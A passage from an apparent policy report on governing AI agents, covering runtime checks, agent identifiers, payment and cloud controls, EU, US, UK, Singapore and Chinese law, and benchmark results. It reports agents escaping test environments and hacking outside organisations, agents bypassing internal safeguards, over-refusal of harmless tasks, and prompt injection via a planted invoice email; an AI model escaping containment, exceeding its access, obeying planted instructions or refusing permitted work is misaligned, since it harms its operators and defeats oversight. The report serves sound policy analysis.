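A more technical proposal is to check each step while the agent works. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue for regulating the sequence of steps. Reading a customer database is normal, and so is emailing someone outside the company, but doing the second straight after the first may be a leak. An ordinary permission system can't catch this, because it allows or blocks each kind of action regardless of what came before.

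They define a policy as a function that takes four inputs and returns the probability of a violation:

probability of violation = policy(agent, steps so far, proposed next step, state of the organisation).

The function always gives the same answer for the same inputs, although the agent may behave differently each time. With invented numbers, a policy for the small firm might return 0.01 for a payment to a known account and 0.4 for a payment to an account number that first appeared in an email the agent had just read. If the firm held any payment that scored above 0.1 for a person to check, the $8,000 payment would be held. The person could also see why, which is more helpful than a screen showing only the right name and amount.

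Kaptein and colleagues argue that the check must run outside the agent. They call safeguards inside it "self-regulation", because an agent that can write code could bypass them, for example by writing its own program for sending email. They present no experiments and assume that organisations can write useful policies. Two of them work for Kyvvu, a company with an interest in the subject. The formula doesn't help with the difficult part, which is choosing 0.4 rather than 0.04.

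*Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds that orchestration can enforce only requirements that software can judge from the information available during a run. The framework can tell that the account number came from an email, but not whether the supplier has really changed banks.

The main objection to any rule for frameworks is that people can easily copy or rewrite them. In their essay on agents that nobody controls, the economist Tyler Cowen and Pearson describe an agent as a "while loop", a script that calls a model repeatedly. Someone who dislikes the official framework can write another script or delete a required check from an open-source one. The agent may even do the editing itself. OpenClaw, for example, keeps a file describing the agent's character, and the default text asks the agent to tell its user if it changes the file. A duty on framework makers would therefore help firms that want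 a safe product but do little about people who don't want one.

Desai and Riedl (2026) doubt that AI agents need new rules modelled on those for human agents. They point to the client-server design of modern software, in which one program sends requests that another can refuse. According to The Regulatory Review, they think this design may already constrain software agents more tightly than the law constrains human ones, and they want developers to build agents that explain their plans before acting. Kolt (2026) is less confident, arguing that monitoring and enforcement may not work when agents make decisions people can't interpret, at a speed and scale people can't follow. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure, starting with ways to see what agents are doing.

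### Tool providers and agent identifiers

The most developed proposals for that infrastructure concern what an agent should have to show when it calls a tool or visits a website. Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier. Two firms may use the same software with different instructions and permissions, so an identifier for the product alone would not show which firm caused a problem.

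The identifier could also link the agent to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The identifier could also carry certificates showing, for example, which tools the agent can use and how much it may do without asking.

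Existing logins help identify agents, but each works for only one service. If an agent misbehaves at a bank and then at a shop, neither company can tell from its own login records that the same agent was involved. A shared identifier would connect the two sets of records. It could also connect an agent to the sub-agents it creates, which would matter if someone split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces.

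It is less clear who would issue these identifiers. Chan and colleagues suggest building on accounts, such as Google's, that people already use to log in to other companies' websites. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) prefers a blockchain-based registry with three levels. The lowest gives the agent a unique identifier, the middle adds legal protections to attract volunteers, and the highest requires a surety bond, which is money set aside to cover claims. US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify standards for authenticating agents to online platforms. The bill would also require consumer agents to keep records and to act only within limits the user can revoke.

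An issuer has to be honest as well as available. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from being certified. A careless registry could similarly make fraudulent agents look trustworthy.

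Somebody must also require agents to show the identifier. A service that deals only with agents can turn away any agent without one. A shop can't, because it also serves people and ordinary programs that have no identifier, and it may not know which visitors are agents, since tests meant to tell humans from machines are unreliable. Chan and colleagues suggest a separate interface for agents, with faster service and higher limits to encourage them to use it. If a malicious program began to spread among agents, the shop could close that interface and keep serving people. They warn that the opportunity may not last, since an agent that can use the ordinary website well has less reason to use a separate interface.

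Other companies then have to recognise the identifier, check it and act on what it reveals. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an identifier is useful only if the parties an agent deals with can recognise it. But a system that lets one firm review or reverse its own agent's actions works even if no other firm has one. Thieves could also steal identifiers, and leaked logs could show attackers which agents handle valuable accounts.

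Identifiers help to find whoever is behind an agent, but they do little when someone else deceives an honest owner's agent, unless the accompanying certificate limits what the agent may do. In the invoice case, the firm's agent would have presented a genuine identifier while sending the money to the thief.

### Banks and cloud hosts

Denton argues for regulating AI agents through payment systems in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. He works in the Bank's payments operations but writes in a personal capacity. He argues that controls on advanced chips can affect who trains a powerful model, but that a finished model becomes more capable when someone connects it to tools, and that money is among the most useful of these. An agent that can pay can hire people, buy more computing power or advertise.

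Payments also have practical advantages for a regulator. They come in amounts that anyone can count, they pass through a fairly small number of companies, and those companies already have to watch for money laundering and can block transactions. The controls are reversible too. A government that worries too much about agents this year can raise their spending limits next year. Denton lists five possible measures:

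- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the APIs through which agents reach payment systems
- limits on what an agent's wallet may pay for, or on the number or value of its payments
- systems that flag unusual payments by agents and pass them on for review
- powers, prepared in advance, to cut agents off in a high-risk situation.

The measures would prevent different problems. Denton mentions a *Washington Post* journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. No sensible spending limit would have stopped that. A $10,000 limit would not have stopped the invoice payment either, but a rule that the agent could pay only existing accounts would have. The power to cut agents off is meant for emergencies, and would stop thousands of legitimate payments along with the dangerous ones.

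Denton goes too far in suggesting that an agent without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale, because an agent can leak a hospital's patient records or delete a company's database without paying anyone. His plan also depends on knowing which wallets belong to agents, but the small firm's agent pays from the firm's ordinary account. Cowen and Pearson point out that an agent that was refused an account could pay a person to open one, so they expect any law that treats agents differently from people to be hard to enforce.

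Cloud hosts control the machines on which agents run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies supplying computing power protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing, verify what customers report, and restrict customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues think hosts could do much of this without reading customers' data, because billing and hardware records can reveal how much computing a job uses and probably whether it is training a model or running one. Those records can't show what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

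Heim and colleagues designed the scheme for the largest AI projects, as a supplement to rules for developers. It would be much less useful against ordinary agents. A bookkeeping agent that rents its model through an API, for example, needs no more computing than many other programs. They do mention disabling a system that spreads like a computer worm, which a host could do once somebody had identified it. They also warn that customers could move to countries with weaker rules unless many governments took part.

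### Agents with no accountable owner

The argument for regulating receiving platforms is strongest when there is nobody else to regulate. Cowen and Pearson call an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. Its owner may have died, or may be a shell company with no assets. Some people release agents deliberately. A long chain of agents creating other agents could also produce untethered agents without anyone intending it.

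The law can't give orders to such an agent, so Cowen and Pearson consider giving orders to everyone it deals with. Following Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, they compare an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality. Lawful ports may turn such a ship away, and lawful companies could likewise refuse an agent that can't show a registration. Cowen and Pearson would begin with sellers of computing power, because no agent can run without it. The law could also make companies liable for the conduct of any unregistered agent they dealt with, which would give most of them a strong reason to refuse.

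Cowen and Pearson acknowledge that an agent could escape the system by running on privately owned hardware, using stolen credentials or renting computing from a provider that ignores the rules. It could also keep its wealth in cryptocurrency. They describe their work as a test of an idea, not a recommendation. Joining the system is also a puzzle, because if registration requires capital, an agent without a backer must first earn the money outside the system, which shows that it can survive there.

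Cryptocurrency may be the least serious of these gaps. Denton observes, as do Cowen and Pearson, that an agent will usually want something sold for ordinary money, such as hardware or electricity, so it will have to convert its funds. Denton expects exchanges and similar services to remain points of control. Private hardware is a more serious gap, because an agent that already has a computer and an open-weight model needs to buy very little. Stolen credentials are worse still for a rule that relies on refusing unregistered agents, because the bank or shop believes it is dealing with a registered one.

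Broughel, replying to Cowen and Pearson, defends the general method. Its poor reputation in the United States comes in large part from Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department began in 2013 and ended in 2017. Officials pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. Broughel thinks the mistake was to target lawful businesses and to do it by quietly pressuring banks. On this view, a rule against agents with no accountable owner would be defensible if a legislature passed it openly and aimed it at conduct that nobody defends.

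Broughel replies to the objection about evasion that every regulation misses some of the people it is meant for. Criminals open accounts under false names, but that is no reason for banks to stop checking identities. Broughel would judge a rule by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect enforcement, but it doesn't address how much the rule would burden everyone else. A shop that was liable for serving unregistered agents but couldn't recognise them would have to check all its customers. Broughel also accepts that regulation would mostly fail to reach fully untethered agents.

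He also suggests a small fee on each agent transaction, collected by payment companies and sellers of computing power. Spam flourishes because sending an email costs nothing. At a penny each, ten million messages would cost $100,000. The fee would discourage abuse that depends on huge numbers of nearly worthless attempts. It would not deter the invoice thief, whose $8,000 would cover 800,000 such fees.

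### Dividing the duties

Since each point misses something, many authors recommend a combination. Wang would let model providers and their regulators decide which capabilities are too dangerous to release, and give the deployer the final say over particular actions in its business. Each important action would carry a record of the rule that applied, who approved the action and what happened. Wang developed this record-keeping scheme and is affiliated with the company Ond Holdings, so Wang has an interest in the recommendation. Dividing the decisions this way is still sensible, because each party gets the decision it knows most about.

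In the small firm's case, a duty on the model provider to train against planted instructions could be combined with the framework's record of where the account number came from and the bank's check of the payee's name. The thief would have to get past all three, and no company would have to judge something it couldn't see.

The usual objection to sharing responsibility is that nobody ends up responsible. A policy brief by interface, a European think tank, calls this the "many hands" problem. When several companies build and run an agent, it is difficult to establish which of them is accountable, and the unpredictability of agents makes it difficult to prove that anyone could have prevented the harm. Each company can also assume that another has made the check. For example, a bank that knows the framework has safeguards may look less carefully at the payments it sends.

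Hacker and Holweg describe a case in which dividing the duties has already gone wrong. Under the AI Act, an employer that uses a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants can become the legal provider of a high-risk system, responsible for the quality of training data it has never seen. Model providers have the information, but EU negotiators removed their duty to cooperate in such cases. Hacker and Holweg consider compliance almost impossible, so they want the duty restored.

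Lawmakers could reduce the problem by giving each company a task that an inspector can check separately. For example, an inspector could check whether the framework recorded the source of the account number and whether the bank compared the names. But a convincing fraud could still succeed after every company had done its job, and lawmakers would have to decide who bears the loss.

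## What current law asks of each party

Legislators wrote most of the law that applies to AI agents before many people used them. The European Union has the most detailed rules, which divide duties among the makers of models, the makers of finished AI systems and the organisations that use those systems. American state laws on AI safety cover a few large model developers. Regulators in Britain and Singapore expect the deployer to take the main responsibility, and China regulates whoever offers an AI service to the public.

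### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says an agent usually combines two things the Act already covers: a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, and an AI system, which is the model together with an interface and whatever else people need to use it. The rules for models and systems therefore both apply, although the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

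A model provider must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on its model. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models as capable as the most advanced ones, whose failures could spread across the EU market. A model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether the Commission places it in this class. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents. A provider must also notify the Commission's AI Office if it expects a model still in training to cross the threshold for this class.

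A company that supplies a finished agent under its own name, often the framework maker, is a system provider. Its heaviest duties apply only if the system is high-risk, meaning that it is a safety component of a regulated product or is intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment or the administration of justice. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, make it suitably accurate and secure, and enable a person to monitor and stop it. Its deployer must assign competent people to oversee it.

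Paying a supplier's invoices is not one of the listed uses, so the maker of the small firm's agent would mainly have to comply with the Act's bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation, and its rules on telling people they are dealing with AI. The firm would have to take steps to help its staff understand AI, but would not have to bring anyone to a particular level.

Even the high-risk duties are not yet in force, because EU lawmakers postponed them in July 2026. The technical standards companies need were late, and many national authorities weren't ready. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Makers of agents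 release new versions often, so few could rely on this exemption for long, but it gives them a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

For now, the EU mostly regulates agents through the companies that train the models. Those companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, which more than a thousand people and organisations helped draft and which was published in July 2025. A provider that follows the code is presumed to comply with the Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, 24 providers have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused.

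The code's requirements cover agents in more detail than the Act's. Signatories must assess at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must test the model as part of an agent, with tools and surrounding software, and consider whether it might collude with other AI systems. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or withhold it.

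The code is much weaker on safeguards for agents in use. It lists ways of identifying AI systems, much like the agent identifiers Chan and colleagues propose, along with communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. But each provider decides which of these are suitable and necessary. The code also doesn't cover emergency stops at the model level. A model provider could follow it carefully and still do nothing about a planted email that costs a small firm $8,000, because a loss of that size is not a systemic risk.

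### Why these roles fit agents badly

In *Regulating AI Agents*, the legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that the Act covers agents in principle but doesn't suit them. The Act assumes that a regulator can assess a product before sale, that its risks will then stay fairly stable, and that each risk belongs to an identifiable company. But an agent's risks change whenever its user gives it a new permission.

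Even ordinary software is hard to classify as high-risk or not. Gardhouse and her coauthors cite a 2023 study in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. Agents raise further questions. An agent that trains a company's staff may or may not count as vocational education, and one that reads leases may start to resemble a tool for weighing evidence if the parties go to court.

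Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Many general-purpose agents would therefore fall under the heavier duties for high-risk systems. The guidelines would also give framework makers a reason to prohibit whole fields of use in their terms, even if they can't tell whether customers comply.

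The duties themselves also fit agents poorly. A provider must declare how accurate a high-risk system is, which makes sense for software that recognises images. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, so there may be no correct answer to measure it against. For human oversight, the Act requires something like a stop button, but a person can use one only if they understand what the agent is doing as it acts. The small firm's owner might press it only after the bank has sent the money.

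System providers must explain an agent's limits to customers and detect its failures, but doing so also depends on facts that only the model provider has. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the information model providers must disclose is insufficient for this. The July 2026 amendment helps in one situation. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one, so the employer in Hacker and Holweg's example of screening job applicants could still lack the information it needs.

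The Act's biggest gap is its coverage of tool providers. A company that supplies an agent's search or email service is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the Act regulates it mainly through contracts. A supplier of a tool used in a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with the system's provider, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The payment service in the invoice case would have no such duty, because the agent is not high-risk. The Act also exempts tools and components released under free and open-source licences. Their makers could hardly sign an agreement with everyone who downloads them, but the exemption covers much of the software people use to build agents.

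These criticisms apply less strongly to model providers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt accept that the model is the best place to prevent some harms, such as the reproduction of sensitive training data. For other harms, they want regulators to monitor how agents behave in use instead of relying on reports filed before release. They also want regulators to draw on contract, tort and financial law.

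### Who enforces the Act, and what they have done so far

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. However, when a system comes from the same company or corporate group as its model, the AI Office usually supervises both. If a large model provider sells its own bookkeeping agent, one authority can therefore examine both the agent and the model. If a start-up builds a similar agent on the same model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. After a failure, neither authority would have the whole record unless they shared their information.

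Both have strong powers. According to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, the AI Office has powers over model providers such as demanding documents, testing models and requiring corrections. The Office can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the systems it supervises, it can also inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. In some circumstances authorities can ask third parties to restrict access to an AI system's API, so the EU can already cut off a dangerous agent through somebody other than its maker. The Act gives victims no right to sue. The small firm could complain to an authority, but would need another law to recover its $8,000.

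Staffing may limit these powers more than the legal text does. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, in six units, some of which promote AI instead of regulating it. The experts who led the code's drafting wanted 200 people to implement the Act, half of them in the safety unit. METR, a private organisation that mostly tests what agents can do, employs 30 people on that work alone. It offers research engineers $200,000 to $340,000 a year, while the AI Office pays its senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000.

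The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

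Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster Euronews, describes two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent requests to both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

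Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Huxiu explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and that most of the provider's duties begin when it places the model on the market. A company could therefore argue that a model that breaks out during testing is not yet regulated. The Act does require providers to notify the AI Office about some models during training, so its drafters did not mean to ignore everything before release, but this duty is much narrower than a duty to contain the model.

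The AI Office has so far asked questions but has not found a breach. Before its powers began, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press that it intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

### Who pays under the EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive sets out who must compensate a person harmed by a defective product. It covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the victim has to show only a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

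The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has someone else develop it and sells it under its own name. For a commercial agent, this is normally the framework maker. A component can be intangible, and includes a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A model or a built-in search or email tool could be a component of an agent. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer if the manufacturer built the component in or agreed to its inclusion. If the user adds a tool that the manufacturer never approved, the manufacturer has a good argument that it is not responsible for the tool. Anyone who makes a substantial modification outside the original maker's control becomes the product's manufacturer.

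Suppose a woman buys an agent to organise her computer, and a defect in the model causes the agent to delete her only copies of her family photographs. She could claim the whole loss from either the framework maker or the model provider, and leave them to divide it. The companies could not use their terms of service to exclude the claim. They also could not reduce her compensation because a hacker had exploited the defect. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective, a court can presume that it was, provided she shows that a defect is likely.

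The small firm in the invoice case could not claim under these rules, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data they don't use for professional purposes. The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, so even a private person whose agent paid a thief would probably have to rely on other law. This is a serious limitation for agents, because much of their work involves handling money and business records.

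The Directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developers supply without a commercial purpose. Volunteers who maintain a free framework are therefore not liable under it, but a company that sells an agent built on the framework is liable for the framework's defects. This rule fits Shavell's concern about people who can't pay, because it places the loss on a business that chose to use the software. The Directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to seek reimbursement from a small company that supplied a defective software component. This protects small tool providers but weakens their incentive to be careful, which is the risk Pommey identifies when large firms buy from small ones.

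Victims enforce the Directive by suing in national courts. It has no regulator and imposes no fines. It applies only to products marketed after 9 December 2026, so no court can have applied it to an agent yet.

### American states regulate the largest developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It followed the veto of SB 1047, which Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised for its threshold. SB 53 still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, but it places the heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The total number of operations includes those a developer uses to train the model further, which resolves one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's questions about counting.

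A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes the results of its risk assessments. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

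The definition of catastrophic risk was partly written with agents in mind. It covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. But there must be a risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The invented example of 10,000 invoice frauds a year would fall far short, because the total was only $80 million, spread over thousands of separate incidents.

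New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, including by adopting the $500 million revenue threshold. Once it takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over an agent under SB 53.

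*Regulating AI Agents* presents the two laws as an alternative to the EU's approach because they address the developer as well as the product. This spares regulators from guessing what an agent is for, but it also means the laws impose no duties on a framework maker, a tool provider or a bank unless the same company is also a large model developer. Huxiu adds that an Illinois law expressly covers model development, so it might apply to an agent that escapes during testing, but that the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin when a developer deploys a model.

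The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so pre-emption (the displacement of state law by federal law) would require an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. Senator Warner's bill on consumer agents is still a proposal. Other federal law applies to the receiving platform without mentioning agents, chiefly the statute on unauthorised computer access and the rules on disputed bank transfers.

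In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud hosts. It would have required American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal resembled part of what Heim and colleagues recommended.

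The department had not finalised the rule when the administration changed in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which had called for the reports on model training. The identity checks rested on an older order from the end of Trump's first term, so a later administration could revive them without new legislation. Even as proposed, the rule covered only foreign customers and, like Heim and colleagues' scheme, would have done little about ordinary agents.

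### Britain and Singapore look to the deployer

Britain relies on existing regulators, four of which work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom. In a joint statement on 30 October 2026, they said that the organisation that deploys an agent is responsible for it. A firm cannot excuse a breach of consumer or data protection law by saying that its software acted alone.

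The forum's members can penalise organisations, though the forum itself cannot. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine an organisation up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for a serious breach of data protection law. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine up to 10% of turnover for breaches of consumer law, and Ofcom has a similar power over online platforms. The Financial Conduct Authority has no fixed upper limit on its fines and can also take action against individual senior managers. None of them appears to have penalised anyone over an agent's actions yet.

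Holding the deployer responsible means a regulator doesn't have to define an agent or work out which layer of the software failed. The regulator can also find the deployer, which usually has a business in the country. In the invoice case, however, the deployer is the victim, so this approach leaves it with the loss.

Under British regulation of finance, data and online content, firms are expected to identify risks, introduce safeguards, watch for failures and correct them. Reed and colleagues argue that a firm that rents an agent may be unable to identify the risks, because its suppliers may know of weaknesses that it doesn't. They add that people's legal responsibility for their human agents or machines depends on what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took, and is not absolute.

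A deployer could use that argument after a truly strange failure, but would have more trouble using it after a prompt injection, because model providers and security agencies have warned about that danger so often. Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the deployer but also regulate its suppliers, according to what each knew and could have prevented.

Singapore takes a similar position through advice. In its 2026 framework, IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's access and powers before they deploy it, make named people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life and help users understand their own responsibilities. The framework is much more specific about agents than British or EU law, and even covers approvals for irreversible actions. But it is voluntary, so IMDA can't fine anyone for ignoring it.

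Binding law still applies to what the agent does. If a company's agent leaked customers' records, Singapore's data protection regulator could fine the company up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore, whichever was higher. The framework might matter indirectly, because a company that had ignored well-known official advice would find it harder to claim it had taken reasonable care. There appears to be no public record of a penalty in Singapore over an agent.

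### China regulates whoever offers the service

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, were written for systems that produce text and images, but they also affect agents. They apply to anyone who provides a generative AI service to the public in China, including through an API. They can therefore cover both a model provider and a company that sells an agent built on someone else's model. Each is responsible for the content its service generates. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

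The Measures impose a duty to refuse service, which is unusual at this point in the chain. A provider that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activity must respond, for example by warning the customer, restricting functions or ending the service. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. In Kraakman's terms, the provider is both a bouncer and a whistleblower. The duty would apply to a fraudster who ran an agent through a Chinese provider's API, if the provider noticed. It would not help with the invoice email, because the customer there did nothing illegal.

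The Measures do not cover companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A manufacturer that runs an agent only for its own purchasing would be subject to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads enforcement, together with other ministries. They can order corrections, suspend a service or impose fines under those other laws. There is no well-known case in which they have used the Measures to punish a company for an agent's actions.

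### The jurisdictions compared

The table includes a column for the deployer because Britain and Singapore place most of the responsibility on deployers. "General law" means law that applies whether or not anyone used an agent, such as contract, negligence, data protection or banking law.

| Jurisdiction | Model provider | Framework maker | Tool provider | Receiving platform | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
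| EU | AI Act duties in force, strictest for systemic-risk models; liable for defective components | Transparency duties now; high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028; liable as manufacturer | Written agreement if part of a high-risk system, with an open-source exemption; may be liable for a defective component | General law | Supports staff's understanding of AI now; oversees high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
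| US | SB 53 in force; RAISE from January 2027; mainly large developers | General law, unless also a large model developer | General law | General law, including on bank transfers; cloud identity rule proposed in 2024 but not finalised by January 2025 | General law |
| UK | General law | General law | General law | Existing financial and online platform regulation | Main responsibility under the DRCF statement, through existing law |
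| Singapore | General law | General law | General law | General law | Voluntary IMDA framework; binding general law |
| China | Content, registration and refusal duties if it serves the public | Same duties if it offers the agent to the public | General law, unless it offers a generative AI service itself | General law | General law for purely internal use |

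## Experiments: how much harm a safeguard at each point prevents

Laws that place duties on model providers or deployers assume that those parties have safeguards that work. Experiments can test this assumption if they report both how much harm a safeguard prevents and how much legitimate work it blocks, because an agent that refuses every request does no harm but is useless.

### Training the model to refuse

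*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentHarm, an early test of whether agents refuse harmful work. It gives an agent 110 openly harmful jobs, such as fraud and cybercrime, and simulated tools to do them with. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 48% to 55% of the jobs. Adding a jailbreak, text designed to get round a model's refusals, reduced the share it refused from 49% to 14%.

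Some newer models refuse far more often. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) tested seven models on 208 scenarios based on AgentHarm. The refusal rate was 84.1% for a Claude model and 95.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Adding a safety gate raised those rates to 90.9% and 100%, but it made little difference for models that had hardly ever refused, because they carried out the harmful task before the gate had any warning sign to act on. A framework maker using such a gate would still depend on the model provider's training.

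Unlike the previous two tests, *SEAM* (2026) shows how much useful work is lost to refusals, because it pairs each harmful task with a harmless counterpart. It tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. Open-weight models and several flagship models carried out 70.9% to 91.6% of the harmful tasks when they acted without reasoning first, and 17.5% to 51.9% when they reasoned. Apart from one weak model, they completed at least 91.8% of the harmless tasks, so reasoning made them much safer with little loss of useful work.

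A separate group of five proprietary models did the harm far less often, but three of them completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless twins. Claude Opus 5 stopped on roughly a quarter to a third of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did the harm in 0.2% of tasks, mainly because it looped until it ran out of steps in 93% of runs. A regulator who looked only at the harm figures would have rated that agent very highly. Anthropic reports a milder form of this trade-off in its own coding tests, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

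### Training the model to resist planted instructions

Refusal training does little to protect an honest owner whose agent reads a malicious email. The best-known early benchmark for this kind of attack, called prompt injection, is AgentDojo (2024), which tests whether planted text can make an agent do something outside its assigned task.

A public competition later tested 13 models against human attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. Unlike an invoice thief, the attackers could see the whole conversation.

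*INFUSE* (2026) found a much higher average, 19.6%, across 19 models. The two experiments used different attacks, models and definitions of success, so their results don't conflict. In *INFUSE*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to fall for only 3.2% of attacks, but this score is also misleadingly good because a spending limit had cut the model's runs short.

Rates per attempt can also make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can try repeatedly. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A law that set a maximum success rate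 for attacks would have to specify the environment and the number of attempts, or providers would choose the ones that made their models look safest.

### What survives in an open-weight model

GPT-OSS-120B's refusal rate of 95.5% applies only to the version that OpenAI published, not to a copy that a fraudster has retrained. Some models don't need retraining to assist with harmful tasks. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped with offensive hacking without objecting.

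Moonshot tried a different approach with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This should last longer than training a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the missing ability has to teach it to the model rather than just remove a refusal.

In Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained with some data removed, solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so removing the data undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Users don't seem to have lost much, since the released model scored 65.7% on a general coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

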